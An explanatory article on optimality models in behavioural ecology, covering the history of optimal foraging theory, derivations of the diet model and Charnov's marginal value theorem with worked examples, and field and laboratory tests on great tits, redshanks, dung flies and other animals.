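# Optimality models and the phenotypic gambit in behavioural ecology

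## What an optimality model is and how the method spread

Behavioural ecology explains animals' behaviour by how it helps them survive and reproduce. The field took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when, according to West, Dall and colleagues in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, researchers brought evolutionary theory and ecology into the study of animal behaviour. The optimality model is one of its main tools. The modeller lists the options open to an animal, picks a quantity that its behaviour might maximize, such as energy gained per minute, and states the limits the animal works under. The modeller then calculates which option is best within those limits and predicts that the animal will take it. Researchers test the prediction by watching real animals.

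Natural selection is the reason to expect them to take it. When individuals differ in an inherited trait that affects how many surviving offspring they leave, the versions that leave more offspring become more common over the generations. Biologists call an individual's expected genetic contribution to later generations its fitness, and often measure it by counting surviving offspring. An organism's genotype is the set of genes it carries, and its phenotype is its observable traits, including behaviour.

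A behaviour can increase fitness in this sense even if it kills the animal. A male redback spider somersaults into the female's jaws while mating, and she often eats him. West and colleagues explain this by comparing what the male gains and loses. Being eaten prolongs the mating and makes the female less likely to mate with a rival, so the male fertilizes more of her eggs. He loses little by dying, because he would probably never find another receptive female if he escaped.

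Explanations of this kind depend on four past conditions, which McNamara, Houston and Collins list in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*. The animal's ancestors faced a similar situation; genes partly determined how they dealt with it; their behaviour varied genetically; and the differences affected how many surviving offspring each produced over its lifetime. Selection then tends to fill the population with individuals of high fitness. But theorists have found genetic systems in which selection lowers a population's average fitness even when all four conditions hold. Most modellers set that problem aside and treat inheritance in the simplest way, a bet that Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit in 1984.

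### The parts of a model

In 1978 the British biologist John Maynard Smith published a review of optimization in evolutionary biology. He argued that every optimality model contains constraints, an optimization criterion and an assumption about heredity, whether or not the modeller states them.

The constraints include the strategy set, which is the set of options the model allows (Maynard Smith called this the "phenotype set"). Without such limits the question has no sensible answer, because the best conceivable animal would live for ever and lay eggs constantly. Other constraints are facts the modeller treats as fixed, such as how long a bird takes to open a mussel or how fast its energy reserves run down overnight.

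The criterion is the quantity the modeller assumes selection has maximized. In principle this is fitness, but researchers can rarely count the lifetime offspring that result from one feeding decision, so they use a substitute called a currency. The usual currency is net energy gained per unit time, on the reasoning that an animal that feeds faster will leave more young.

Selection can improve a trait only if offspring resemble their parents in it. Modellers often assume this resemblance without saying anything more about genes.

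Maynard Smith illustrated the scheme with the gaits of mammals. The problem is to find the pattern of leg movements that uses the least energy at a given speed. The strategy set is the range of possible gaits, the fixed constraints are anatomy and mechanics, and the currency to be minimized is the energy spent at that speed. The hereditary assumption is that animals whose gait uses less energy have offspring that move in the same way.

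A much simplified version of the problem can be solved in a few lines. Suppose that only one feature of the gait can vary: *t*, the time in each stride when no foot touches the ground. Let *V* be the animal's speed, *M* its mass, and *s* the distance it travels in each stride with a foot on the ground. In every stride the muscles must swing the legs forward and back, at an energy cost that grows with the square of the speed; call it *kV*², where *k* depends on how heavy the legs are. To stay airborne for a time *t* the body must also leave the ground with an upward velocity of *gt*/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and that takes energy of *Mg*²*t*²/8. The animal covers a distance of *s* + *Vt* per stride, so the energy it spends per metre is

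E(t) = (kV² + Mg²t²/8) / (s + Vt)

A longer time in the air spreads the cost of swinging the legs over more ground, but it demands a bigger push. Energy per metre is lowest where the derivative of *E* is zero, which happens when

Mg²(st/4 + Vt²/8) = kV³

At low speed the right-hand side is tiny, so the best *t* is close to zero, and it rises with speed. The animal should therefore keep a foot on the ground when it moves slowly and leave the ground when it moves fast, which is roughly what a horse does when it goes from a walk to a gallop.

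The prediction depends on the model's assumptions. This version ignores the energy that tendons store and return, so a real animal might well do better with a longer leap than the formula gives. The currency may also be wrong, since an antelope fleeing a cheetah does not benefit from saving energy. If observed gaits departed from the prediction, the mismatch alone would not show which assumption had failed, and a biologist would have to investigate further.

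Researchers who study foraging, the search for food, later adopted a slightly different list of parts. Stephens and Krebs (1986), in *Foraging theory*, which became the standard treatment, divided a model's assumptions into decisions, currency and constraints. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens 1990) set out the basic model of prey choice under those headings. The decision is the probability of attacking each type of prey when the forager meets it. The currency is the long-term average rate of net energy intake. The constraints include the assumptions that the forager cannot search for food while handling it, and that it meets prey one at a time and at random. Heredity, which Maynard Smith had listed as an assumption that needed stating, has no heading in this scheme and became a background assumption.

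### Behaving as if

Optimality models need only assume that selection has left animals behaving as if they had worked out the best course of action. People often confuse this with the claim that animals actually do work it out. West and colleagues insist on the words "as if" because selection produces the appearance of design without a designer, and the spider need not know anything about paternity.

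Some mechanism inside the animal must still produce the behaviour. A vole stays under cover when a hawk is overhead because the hawk frightens it. McNamara and colleagues treat the fear as the mechanism, and the better survival of voles that avoid hawks as the reason voles have it. They expect most such mechanisms to be simple rules that do well in natural circumstances and can go badly wrong elsewhere. For example, birds often prefer to incubate the largest eggs, which probably serves them well in the wild, but experimenters can get them to try to incubate objects too big to be eggs.

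A bird sitting on an absurdly large fake egg would refute the claim that birds compute the best use of their time. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about selection, because the bird's ancestors never met such objects. McNamara and colleagues conclude that anyone using an optimality model to predict behaviour must observe the animal in the environment where the behaviour evolved. This requirement matters because many of the best-controlled tests took place in laboratories. Richard Green, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota Duluth, recalls in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory—in 1990* that he urged experimenters to ask whether they were setting a realistic problem and whether the animal was answering the same question they were asking. He could name published work that failed on such points, though Stephens used one of his bad examples as a good one.

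### From 1966 to the 1990s

Biologists used this reasoning before it had a name. In 1947 the British ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young, because a parent with too many chicks cannot feed them all. His proposal included a strategy set (clutches of different sizes), a currency (surviving young) and a constraint (the food that parents can bring). But most explanations of this type were verbal until about the 1970s.

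Mathematics entered the field through the study of feeding. In late 1966 *The American Naturalist* printed two papers back to back, one by John Emlen and the other by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka. Emlen built an explicit mathematical model of which foods an animal should accept, while MacArthur and Pianka used graphs. Schoener points out in *A Brief History of Optimal Foraging Ecology* that the papers differed in detail but both made the new proposal that an evolved tendency to maximize net energy gained per unit of feeding time could explain why animals are choosy about prey. He takes the coincidence as a sign that ecologists were as ready to accept the idea as to invent it.

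Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, remembered a more sudden start. He wrote that foraging theory "literally did not exist in 1965", when he arrived in Princeton to work with MacArthur. During the following autumn and winter, the two discussed what an animal gains and loses by feeding. Pianka gave MacArthur nearly all the credit and said his own main contribution was the table summarizing the results. Their best-known prediction was that an animal should eat a wide range of foods when food is scarce and narrow its diet when food is plentiful.

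Optimal foraging theory began among ecologists. MacArthur and Pianka studied foraging to find out how broad a range of resources a species would use. Green dates the theory's development from 1966 to about 1976 and its heyday from then to about 1986. He sees interest shifting from ecology to behaviour over those twenty years. Eric Charnov did much to cause this shift. In 1976 he published one paper on prey choice and another on the marginal value theorem, a rule for when a forager should leave a depleting patch of food. In *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* (1990), Green credits Charnov with an explicitly mathematical theory and the striking phrase "optimal foraging". Schoener had used the perhaps more accurate term "feeding strategies".

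Most experimenters learned of the idea from a review, *Optimal foraging* (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977), which sorted the field's problems into four: which foods to eat, which type of patch to feed in, how to divide time among patches, and how to move about. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded that the available data supported the simple models "reasonably well", though they expected those models to need much modification. All three were advocates of the theory, and they called their review selective. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Pyke (1984) attributed the review's success partly to timing, because publications were then increasing exponentially, and partly to its "proselytizing stance". He still thought it too early to judge how useful the theory was.

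In 1978 John Krebs and Nicholas Davies edited *Behavioural Ecology*, a collection that served as a textbook for students of the new field and included a chapter by Krebs on foraging. In this approach, animals solve problems with strategies, and a researcher can derive the best strategy mathematically and test it with methods like those of experimental psychology. Schoener reports that hundreds of papers mentioning optimal foraging appeared in the twenty years after 1966, and that their exponential growth was only beginning to slow by the end. These figures measure how popular the method was and don't show whether its predictions were right.

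During the same decade Maynard Smith and others extended the method to cases where the best action depends on what other animals do. A male deciding whether to fight for a territory, for example, needs a different policy among timid rivals than among fierce ones. The modeller then looks for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly all the animals in a population use it. Sigmund (2005) writes in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* that most of Maynard Smith's obituaries judged this use of game theory his most significant contribution. Opposition also grew, most famously from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who complained in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979) that biologists accepted stories about adaptation because they sounded plausible.

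Stephens and Krebs left the word "optimal" out of the title of their 1986 book after a colleague, Gordon Orians, told them that audiences turned hostile when he spoke of "optimal foraging" but stayed calm when he said "foraging theory". Their book summarized many tests, but they thought the theory needed more testing before anyone could safely apply it to ecology. Green objected that this left out the subject's original purpose. He also noticed how far the field had moved. Its three major reviews, published in 1971, 1977 and 1986, had about 200, 100 and 400 references respectively, but the only works that all three cited were the two papers of 1966.

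Green thought the ideas under test "not very interesting in themselves", and says that interest in the theory eventually declined. West and colleagues describe a steady expansion, in which behavioural ecologists applied their methods to parasites, bacteria, immunity and cancer. Both accounts can be true, because Green is describing a small family of feeding models, while West and colleagues are describing a way of reasoning that stayed in use after interest in those models declined.

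That way of reasoning also changed. From the mid-1980s, modellers began to let the best action depend on the animal's state, such as its energy reserves, and on the time of day or year. In a 1990 survey, Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith defended optimality models as a way to test biologists' understanding of adaptations and constraints, and said the models were not meant to show that evolution produces optimal animals. Stephens urged his colleagues to study the mechanisms foragers use to make choices. During the 1990s, several theorists returned to the question of heredity and asked whether the long-term evolution of the genetic system would bring populations to an optimum after all.

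### What came from economics and engineering

Ecologists borrowed the practice of weighing costs against benefits from economics, along with much of the vocabulary. A feeding animal has limited time, much as a shopper has limited money. Time spent on a poor food item is time not spent searching for a better one, which economists would call an opportunity cost. MacArthur made the parallel explicit in 1972, when he called a chapter on feeding "The economics of consumer choice". Game theory also came from economists.

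Engineers had developed methods for controlling systems that change over time. They specify the available control actions, write equations for how the system's state responds, and search for the policy that scores best on some criterion. Maynard Smith took his account of constraints from this work. Dynamic programming, which finds the best decision for every state by working backwards from a final time, also came into biology from engineering. McNamara and colleagues describe an animal's strategy in these terms, as a rule for controlling its own state while chance events raise and lower it.

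The optimization criterion did not transfer as easily. Engineers choose what to optimize, while economists have to guess what people want or infer it from what they do. West and colleagues argue that biologists are better placed than economists because evolutionary theory identifies fitness as the quantity being maximized. They attribute part of game theory's success in biology to this advantage, and cite precise results such as an explanation of why male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes. McNamara and colleagues make a more modest claim, that the models they review aim at general understanding rather than detailed quantitative prediction.

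The advantage is also smaller than it looks, because a modeller who knows from theory that fitness is the quantity to maximise must still decide how to measure it. Using energy gained per minute relies on a guess about how feeding turns into offspring. McNamara and colleagues explain that even counting offspring can mislead, because some young are in better condition than others, and those born early can start breeding sooner and so leave a larger share of the later population.

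## Choosing what to eat: the diet model and its tests

The diet model uses energy gained per unit time as its currency and treats food choice as a problem of dividing time between searching and handling. A forager spends much of the day handling poor items if it eats everything it finds, and much of the day searching if it takes only the best. Lima, Mitchell and Roth (2003), in *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey*, credit Schoener, Pulliam and Charnov with developing the proposals of 1966 into the present model over the following decade.

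### Deriving the rule

Suppose a forager meets λᵢ items of prey type *i* per second of searching. Each item yields energy *e*ᵢ and takes *h*ᵢ seconds to handle, and the forager attacks with probability *p*ᵢ when it meets one. In *T* seconds of searching it eats λᵢ*p*ᵢ*T* items of that type, gains λᵢ*p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ*T* of energy from them and spends λᵢ*p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ*T* seconds handling them. It cannot search while handling, so the total time is the searching time plus all the handling time. Dividing total energy by total time makes *T* cancel, which leaves the long-term intake rate:

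R = Σλᵢpᵢeᵢ / (1 + Σλᵢpᵢhᵢ)

The forager controls only the probabilities of attack. To find the best one for type *i*, write *A* for the energy that all the other types contribute to the top line, and *B* for 1 plus the handling time that they contribute to the bottom line. Then

R = (A + λᵢpᵢeᵢ) / (B + λᵢpᵢhᵢ)

and the derivative with respect to *p*ᵢ is

dR/dpᵢ = λᵢ(eᵢB − hᵢA) / (B + λᵢpᵢhᵢ)²

The denominator is always positive and *p*ᵢ does not appear in the numerator, so the derivative has the same sign for every value of *p*ᵢ. Intake is therefore highest when the forager attacks every item of type *i* if *e*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ is greater than *A*/*B*, and none if it is smaller.

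The ratio *e*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ is the prey's profitability, the energy it yields per second of handling. *A*/*B* is the rate at which the forager would gain energy if it ignored type *i*. An item is therefore worth eating only if its profitability exceeds *A*/*B*. To find the whole diet, the modeller ranks the types by profitability, starts with the most profitable, and adds the next type as long as its profitability exceeds the intake rate from the types already included.

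Take a forager with two kinds of prey. Prey 1 gives 10 joules (J) in 5 seconds of handling and prey 2 gives 4 J in 4 seconds, so their profitabilities are 2 and 1 J per second. The forager should always eat prey 1. It should ignore prey 2 when prey 1 alone would give it more than 1 J per second:

10λ₁ / (1 + 5λ₁) > 1, or λ₁ > 0.2

That is more than one item of prey 1 for every 5 seconds of searching. At exactly this threshold, the forager spends 5 seconds finding prey 1 and 5 seconds eating it, gaining 10 J in 10 seconds, the same rate as it gets from handling prey 2. The table gives the intake rate, in joules per second, on either side of the threshold.

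| Searching time per prey 1 | Eats prey 1 only | Eats both, one prey 2 per 10 s of searching | Eats both, one prey 2 per 1 s of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 5 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 s | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.20 |

When prey 1 is plentiful, as in the bottom row, eating prey 2 lowers the forager's intake, and the reduction grows as prey 2 becomes more common.

The model makes three predictions. Foragers should add prey types to their diet in order of profitability. They should take either every item of a type or none, which biologists call the zero-one rule. Whether they take a type should depend on how often they meet more profitable types, not on how common that type is. This last prediction is the least obvious, because it means an animal may do best to ignore abundant food.

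The derivation also needs some strong assumptions, which Stephens lists: the forager recognizes each prey type at once, loses no time or energy by meeting an item and leaving it, and already knows every encounter rate, energy value and handling time. He adds that prey count as different types only if the forager can tell them apart. Large and small caterpillars of one species may be two types to a bird, while a harmless insect and the poisonous one it mimics may be a single type.

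### Great tits at a conveyor belt

In the wild, an observer can rarely tell how often a bird meets a given kind of prey. Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, placed five captive great tits, one at a time, beside a moving belt that carried two kinds of prey made from mealworms, one more profitable than the other. They could control how often the bird met each kind by changing what they put on the belt.

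When both kinds of prey came by rarely, the birds took both. When the profitable kind came by more often, the birds ignored the poorer kind, however often it appeared. This was good evidence for the model, because a bird that ate whatever was common would have gone back to the poorer prey once there was enough of it.

But the birds did not switch from eating everything to eating only the best prey in a single step, as the zero-one rule requires. Krebs and his co-workers suggested that the birds were spending time sampling the prey to find out what was available and how profitable it was. They also admitted that they could not distinguish deliberate sampling from mistakes without a model of how a bird ought to sample.

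Another weakness of the experiment concerns the model's assumption that prey arrive at random. A bird that can tell what is coming next faces a different problem, because it may gain more by letting a poor item pass if a good one is just behind it. Krebs said in an interview with Sridhar (2017), published in *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*, that a 1981 paper had corrected the theory behind the experiment. He saw no reason to doubt the results, though he noted that a later team could not repeat all of them.

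In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) presented the birds with the two kinds of mealworm in random order, at four different encounter rates. The birds took the more profitable prey in 95% of cases. Their treatment of the poorer prey depended on how often they met the better kind. Below the critical rate, where the model predicts that birds eat both kinds, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking the poorer prey in 77% of cases. Above that rate, where the model predicts that they refuse the poorer prey, their behaviour differed from always attacking it in 67% of cases, though no bird gave it up completely.

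The birds therefore changed their diet gradually, in the predicted direction and at roughly the predicted point. The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A short test can easily miss a few refusals, so some of the 77% may have been mildly selective. A bird can also differ from "always attack" while still eating much of the prey the model predicts it will leave.

### Why preferences are partial

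Stephens reports that tests have consistently rejected the zero-one rule because foragers show partial preferences, taking some items of a type and leaving others. According to Stephens, the preference for more profitable prey has held up almost everywhere, including in over 75% of the relevant studies counted by Russell Gray, a severe critic of the theory. Results are mixed for the prediction that a type's own abundance does not affect whether it is taken, although Stephens thinks the better studies tend to support it.

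He also argues that the failure of the zero-one rule is unsurprising. In 1985 he had shown that the prediction no longer holds once the model allows any variation in choice. The best probability of attack is always zero or one, and a probability can't go past either limit. If a bird's probability of attacking good prey varies from one meal to the next, it must sometimes fall below one and can never rise above one to compensate, so the average is less than one. For the same reason, a bird whose choices vary will eat some of the prey it would do best to ignore.

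Errors in judging the encounter rate also smooth out the step. Suppose the forager in the worked example follows the rule perfectly but has to estimate how often it meets prey 1, and its estimates scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 0.05 per second. When the true rate is 0.15 per second, below the threshold of 0.2, about 16% of its estimates will be above the threshold, and it will wrongly refuse prey 2 each time. At a true rate of 0.25, it will wrongly accept prey 2 about 16% of the time. An observer who averaged over many meals would see a smooth decline in the use of prey 2, although the forager applied an all-or-nothing rule every time.

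Mistakes near the threshold reduce intake only slightly. At a true rate of 0.25, with one prey 2 for every 10 seconds of searching, a forager that ate every prey 2 would lose only about 1.5% of its intake. Selection is unlikely to produce a sharp switch if a gradual one is nearly as good, so partial preferences on their own are poor evidence against rate maximizing. They also make the model harder to test, because many other rules that favour profitable food would produce a similar gradual decline.

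Some theorists have tried to predict the shape of the decline instead of treating it as noise. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, compared a bird searching for camouflaged prey to a person trying to detect a faint signal in background noise. The bird will sometimes attack things that aren't worth attacking and miss things that are. In their model, the best probability of attack lies between zero and one and changes with the relative frequency of the prey. Great tits in their experiments adjusted in the predicted direction but with a lag, because their behaviour suited average conditions over a span of hours that reached back into the previous day. Such a bird could look badly adapted in a short laboratory session even if its habits worked well in a wood, where conditions may change more slowly.

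*A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (2000) drops the assumption that a predator knows how common prey are across its whole environment. The simulated predators know only the prey numbers within the range of their senses. Because those numbers vary from place to place, a predator refuses poor prey in one spot and accepts them in another, and overall acceptance of poor prey declines gradually as good prey become more common.

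Other explanations change the currency. An animal that needs several nutrients, or can tolerate only so much of a toxin, may do best with a mixture of foods even when one of them gives the most energy per second. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, considers energy intake a reasonable currency for animals that drink nectar, which supplies little besides energy, but much less reasonable for animals whose foods differ in nutritional content. Digestion can also limit what an animal eats. The diet model assumes that intake is limited by the time needed to find and handle food, and *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers* (2018) points out that this assumption fails when a forager can find and handle prey faster than it can digest them.

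### Prey that stay put and prey that escape

The ecologists Sih and Christensen reviewed the published tests in *Optimal diet theory: when does it work, and when and why does it fail?* (2001), and found that the prey's ability to move made a large difference to how well the theory worked. As Lima and colleagues summarize the review, the theory explains at least the basic features of diet choice in many types of predator, though perhaps not in those that feed on mobile prey.

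Mussels are a good example of prey that stay put. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour of the Shore Crab* (2014) describes a classic laboratory study in which Elner and Hughes offered shore crabs mussels of different sizes. While the supply was unlimited, the crabs chose mussels close to the best size predicted by the model. As those ran out, the crabs took less and less valuable mussels, both larger and smaller. The paper cautions that such laboratory tests remove most of the constraints crabs face on the shore.

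*Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* (2021) reports two explanations that Sih and Christensen gave for the diet model's poorer results with mobile prey. One is a measurement error in which researchers often time how long a predator manipulates its prey after catching it but leave out the pursuit. The other is that when prey can escape, a predator's diet depends more on which prey are easy to catch than on which it chooses to attack.

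In the earlier example, suppose prey 1 can now run, each chase lasts 3 seconds, and the predator catches one in four. On average, an attack then yields 2.5 J and takes 4.25 seconds, counting the chase and a one-in-four chance of 5 seconds of handling. The profitability of prey 1 falls from 2 J per second to about 0.6, well below that of prey 2, so the ranking reverses. A researcher who measured only the handling after capture would wrongly conclude that the predator preferred the less profitable prey.

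The model can in principle include chases and failed attacks, so this part of the failure lies in how researchers have applied it. Differences in prey vulnerability are harder to correct for, because they can make a predator look selective when it isn't. A fish that attacked everything it met would still have mostly slow prey in its stomach. Stephens concludes that researchers should watch animals forage, since stomach contents reflect what an animal happened to meet as well as what it chose. They also reflect what it managed to catch.

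The distinction between mobile and immobile prey also helps to explain some results with insects. Cicada killers are large wasps that stock their nests with cicadas. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* (2012) argues that cicadas are in effect immobile prey, because they rely on camouflage and the wasps easily outmanoeuvre them in flight, so the diet model is more likely to work. In a related species, large wasps took large cicadas significantly more often than expected. A population in Arizona never brought in the two smallest local cicadas, but this evidence is less convincing because few of those cicadas were still alive when the wasps were hunting.

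Prey can also respond to being hunted, and Lima and colleagues modelled prey that become more watchful as a predator concentrates on them. The predator may then do better to spread its attacks over two types, so that neither becomes too wary. In one version the predator meets the two types in pairs and can attack only one member of each pair. If the prey never react, it should switch abruptly from one type to the other once it meets more than 0.5 pairs per unit of time. When prey are watchful, the best policy changes gradually, and partial preferences appear even though the predator knows everything and makes no mistakes. If the predator must also spend time stalking prey that it meets singly, it may do best to prefer the type that looks less profitable. These results are theoretical, and the models still assume that the predator maximizes its energy intake.

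### A field test that came undone

One of the best-known tests in the wild appeared in the same 1977 volume of *Animal Behaviour* as the great tit paper. John Goss-Custard watched redshanks, wading birds that pick worms out of estuary mud, over three winters at 16 sites in southern England and South Wales. The birds did not often take small worms except where large ones were scarce. A simulation based on his measurements indicated that ignoring small worms when large ones were abundant would maximize the birds' intake, as the diet model predicted.

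Nearly fifty years later he went back to the data. He had originally worked out the statistics by hand and reduced thousands of observations to one average for each site. Goss-Custard, Whitt and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms Hediste diversicolor*, divided the observations into 107 daily averages. When they used only the variables from the original analysis, they again found that the more food a bird got from large worms, the fewer small ones it took. When they added the season, the state of the tide and the temperature, the relationship reversed: birds that got more food from large worms also took more small ones.

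The original analysis had also treated two species of worm as one kind of food. The redshanks' intake rose with the density of ragworms but fell sharply with the density of catworms, which prey on ragworms. Goss-Custard and colleagues suspect that ragworms retreat deeper into their burrows when catworms are nearby, beyond the reach of a redshank's 4-centimetre bill. If so, even prey that live in mud can move enough to distort a test, because counting the worms in a core of sediment does not show how many a bird can reach.

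The 2026 paper calls the 1977 test "spuriously successful". So many of the old model's assumptions had proved false that a fresh test wasn't worth running, so the paper doesn't show that redshanks fail to maximize their intake. It also doesn't overturn a separate laboratory experiment in which captive redshanks changed their response to small prey according to how many large ones were available. The paper still treats rate maximizing as a useful idea for shorebirds, within limits set by other risks. Oystercatchers, for instance, usually reject the largest cockles, which are potentially more profitable than medium-sized ones, because breaking into them can damage the bird's bill.

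## When to leave a depleting food patch: the marginal value theorem

The diet model assumes that eating one item does not affect the supply of the next. But much food comes in clumps, which a forager depletes as it feeds. A bee working through a group of flowers finds less nectar the longer it stays, and eventually does better to fly to a fresh group. Ecologists call such a clump a patch, and the time an animal spends in it the patch residence time. Charnov's marginal value theorem gives the residence time that maximizes the long-term rate of energy intake.

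### Charnov's condition

Suppose that all patches are alike and that the forager needs τ minutes to travel from one to the next. After *t* minutes in a patch it has gained *g*(*t*) units of food. This gain curve rises steeply at first and flattens as the patch runs down. A forager that stays *t* minutes in every patch gains *g*(*t*) in every τ + *t* minutes, so its intake rate is

R(t) = g(t) / (τ + t)

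The derivative is

dR/dt = [g′(t)(τ + t) − g(t)] / (τ + t)²

which is zero when

g′(t) = g(t) / (τ + t)

The left-hand side is the forager's rate of food gain at the moment it leaves the patch. The right-hand side is its average rate over the whole habitat, including travelling time. Another minute in the patch raises this average only while the patch yields more than the average, so the forager should leave when its gain rate in the patch has fallen to the average for the habitat. The name comes from economics, where the marginal value of something is the worth of one more unit of it, here one more minute in the patch.

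For a worked example, let *g*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−0.1*t*), where 1 stands for all the food in the patch. Each minute the forager finds roughly a tenth of whatever is left. Charnov's condition then becomes

exp(0.1t) = 1 + 0.1(τ + t)

The best stay, found by trial and error, is about 11.5 minutes if travel takes 10 minutes and about 17.5 minutes if it takes 30. A longer journey lowers the average rate of food intake across the habitat, so the forager should stay until its rate in the patch has fallen further.

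When patches differ in quality, the same calculation for each type shows that the forager should leave all of them at the same gain rate. Suppose that half the patches in the example hold twice as much food and that travel takes 10 minutes. The best stay is then about 14 minutes in a rich patch and 7 in a poor one. The forager should leave the poor patches more than 4 minutes sooner than if all the patches were poor, because it now has better places to go.

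The theorem therefore predicts that animals should stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer, when the patch is richer and when the rest of the habitat is poorer. If the gain rate depends only on how much food remains, they should leave every patch at the same density of food, which ecologists call the giving-up density. The theorem assumes that the forager knows the gain curves and the habitat's average gain rate, and that it does nothing else of value while it feeds.

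### What a mistake costs

The table shows what a forager in the worked example would lose by leaving at the wrong time when travel takes 10 minutes.

| Stay | Minutes in patch | Share of the patch eaten | Loss of intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% too short | 5.7 | 44% | 13% |
| 20% too short | 9.2 | 60% | 1.5% |
| Best | 11.5 | 68% | none |
| 20% too long | 13.8 | 75% | 1% |
| 50% too long | 17.2 | 82% | 5% |
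| Twice as long | 22.9 | 90% | 14% |

The intake curve is flat near its peak, so any stay between about 7.6 and 17 minutes earns at least 95% of the maximum rate. A forager that stayed 14 minutes in every patch would lose less than 2% of its intake whether the journey took 10 minutes or 30. As at the diet model's threshold, selection against such small errors is weak, and an animal would need long experience to notice the difference in intake. An experimenter who measures only residence times can therefore reject the exact prediction even though the animals are taking in nearly as much food as possible. A fair test also has to report how much food the animals lost by deviating from the prediction.

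The peak is also lopsided. A forager that leaves early has made a whole journey for a small harvest, while one that stays late still finds a little food. Staying too long should therefore be more common than leaving too early, and a forager that cannot time its departures exactly should aim to leave late. Suppose it always misses its target by 5 minutes, half the time early and half the time late. It would then maximize its intake rate by aiming for 13.2 minutes instead of 11.5, which means overstaying by 15% on average, but the gain in intake is less than 1%.

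### Dung flies and great tits

Geoffrey Parker applied the theorem to mating. Male dung flies wait around fresh cowpats for females that come to lay eggs, and many females already carry another male's sperm. As a male copulates, his sperm displaces his rival's, so the share of eggs he will fertilize rises quickly at first and then more slowly, like the food gained in a patch. In this model, the female is the patch, and travel time includes guarding her while she lays and searching for the next female. The currency is eggs fertilized per minute, which is much closer to fitness than energy is.

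Parker's model predicted that males should copulate for a little over 41 minutes, but they stopped after about 36. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, put the shortfall at 14% and noted that Parker gave no range of values, so it is hard to say how seriously to take the gap. In the worked example, leaving 14% too early would reduce intake by less than 1%.

Parker and Leigh Simmons later refined the model by calculating a separate optimum for each size of male. This accounted for the shorter copulations of large males, which a single optimum for the average male cannot explain. A large male displaces sperm faster and finds his next mate sooner than a small one, and under the theorem both of these favour a shorter stay.

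Richard Cowie tested the theorem in 1977 on great tits in an aviary. He gave them several patches that were equally good at the start, and varied the time and effort needed to travel between them. The birds stayed longer in a patch when travel was harder, as the theorem predicts. Their residence times varied widely around the predicted values, but Nonacs reports that the birds stayed longer than predicted more often than they left early.

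### A consistent error

The same thing happened in most later tests. Nonacs surveyed 26 studies that compared observed residence times with the theorem's quantitative predictions, and behaviour departed from the predictions in 23 of them. In 19 of those 23, the animals mostly stayed too long, in two they left too early, and in two they did both about equally. Another seven studies also had results that did not fit the quantitative predictions, but Nonacs could not determine whether the animals had stayed too long or left too early.

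The size of the error varied widely. Bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% longer than predicted, depending on the conditions, while horned lizards feeding at ant colonies came close to the prediction on average. Guinea pigs matched the prediction in 12 trials and overstayed in six. Blue jays kept searching empty patches. The three studies whose results matched the theorem were of starlings, bumblebees and hummingbirds.

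If overstaying and leaving early were equally likely, 19 or more cases of overstaying out of 21 would turn up about once in 9,000 surveys. The true odds are less extreme, because several of the studies used the same species and similar apparatus. Nonacs also accepted the original researchers' conclusions about which way their animals had erred, without checking their assumptions or calculations. One of his two cases of leaving early, a study of queen bumblebees, did not differ significantly from the prediction. Still, measurement errors should have scattered the results in both directions, so such a lopsided count suggests that the theorem leaves out something that usually makes it worthwhile to stay longer, or that animals share some bias.

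### Adding predators and reserves

Nonacs thought the theorem did not account for what animals may do in a patch besides feeding, such as avoiding predators or looking for mates, or for differences in their energy reserves. He built a simulation that included both factors.

Each of his patches had 20 hiding places and contained 12, 8 or 4 prey. The forager searched one hiding place at random in each time step, used up 1 unit of energy and gained 5 if it found prey. It starved if its reserves fell to zero and could store at most 50 units. A predator might lie in ambush in any patch. The chance of meeting it was 10% in the first time step but fell below 2% by the tenth, because a forager still alive after a long stay is probably alone. Each journey between patches carried a further 5% risk of death.

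Nonacs used dynamic programming to find the best decision for every combination of reserves, remaining prey and danger. He then simulated 20,000 foragers following this policy and compared them with foragers that maximized their intake rate, as the theorem prescribes. He did this for three measures of fitness: how long the forager survived, how much food it brought to its young, and how many matings it obtained. The table gives the fitness of the rate maximizers as a percentage of the fitness of the best policy.

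| Conditions | Survival | Feeding young | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger fades during a stay | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| The same, but travel is safe | 24% | 82% | 51% |
| Constant danger in patches | 78% | 96% | 84% |
| Closest to the theorem's assumptions | 98% | 99% | 91% |

In every set of conditions, the best policy involved staying as long as the theorem predicts or longer in at least one type of patch. This was mainly because a patch where a forager has survived for some time becomes a kind of refuge, while each move risks a new ambush. Making travel safe hardly helped the rate maximizers, because the danger lay mostly in arriving. Well-fed foragers generally stayed longest, since they could get by on slow feeding where they were safe, while those with low reserves behaved more as the theorem predicts. Similarly, in one of the blue jay experiments in the survey, birds that had eaten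 beforehand overstayed more.

The simulation also undermined one of the theorem's qualitative predictions. Foragers following the best policy usually left rich and medium patches at different densities of food. Field researchers who find unequal giving-up densities often conclude that one patch is more dangerous than another, but the simulated foragers left unequal densities even when all patches started out equally dangerous.

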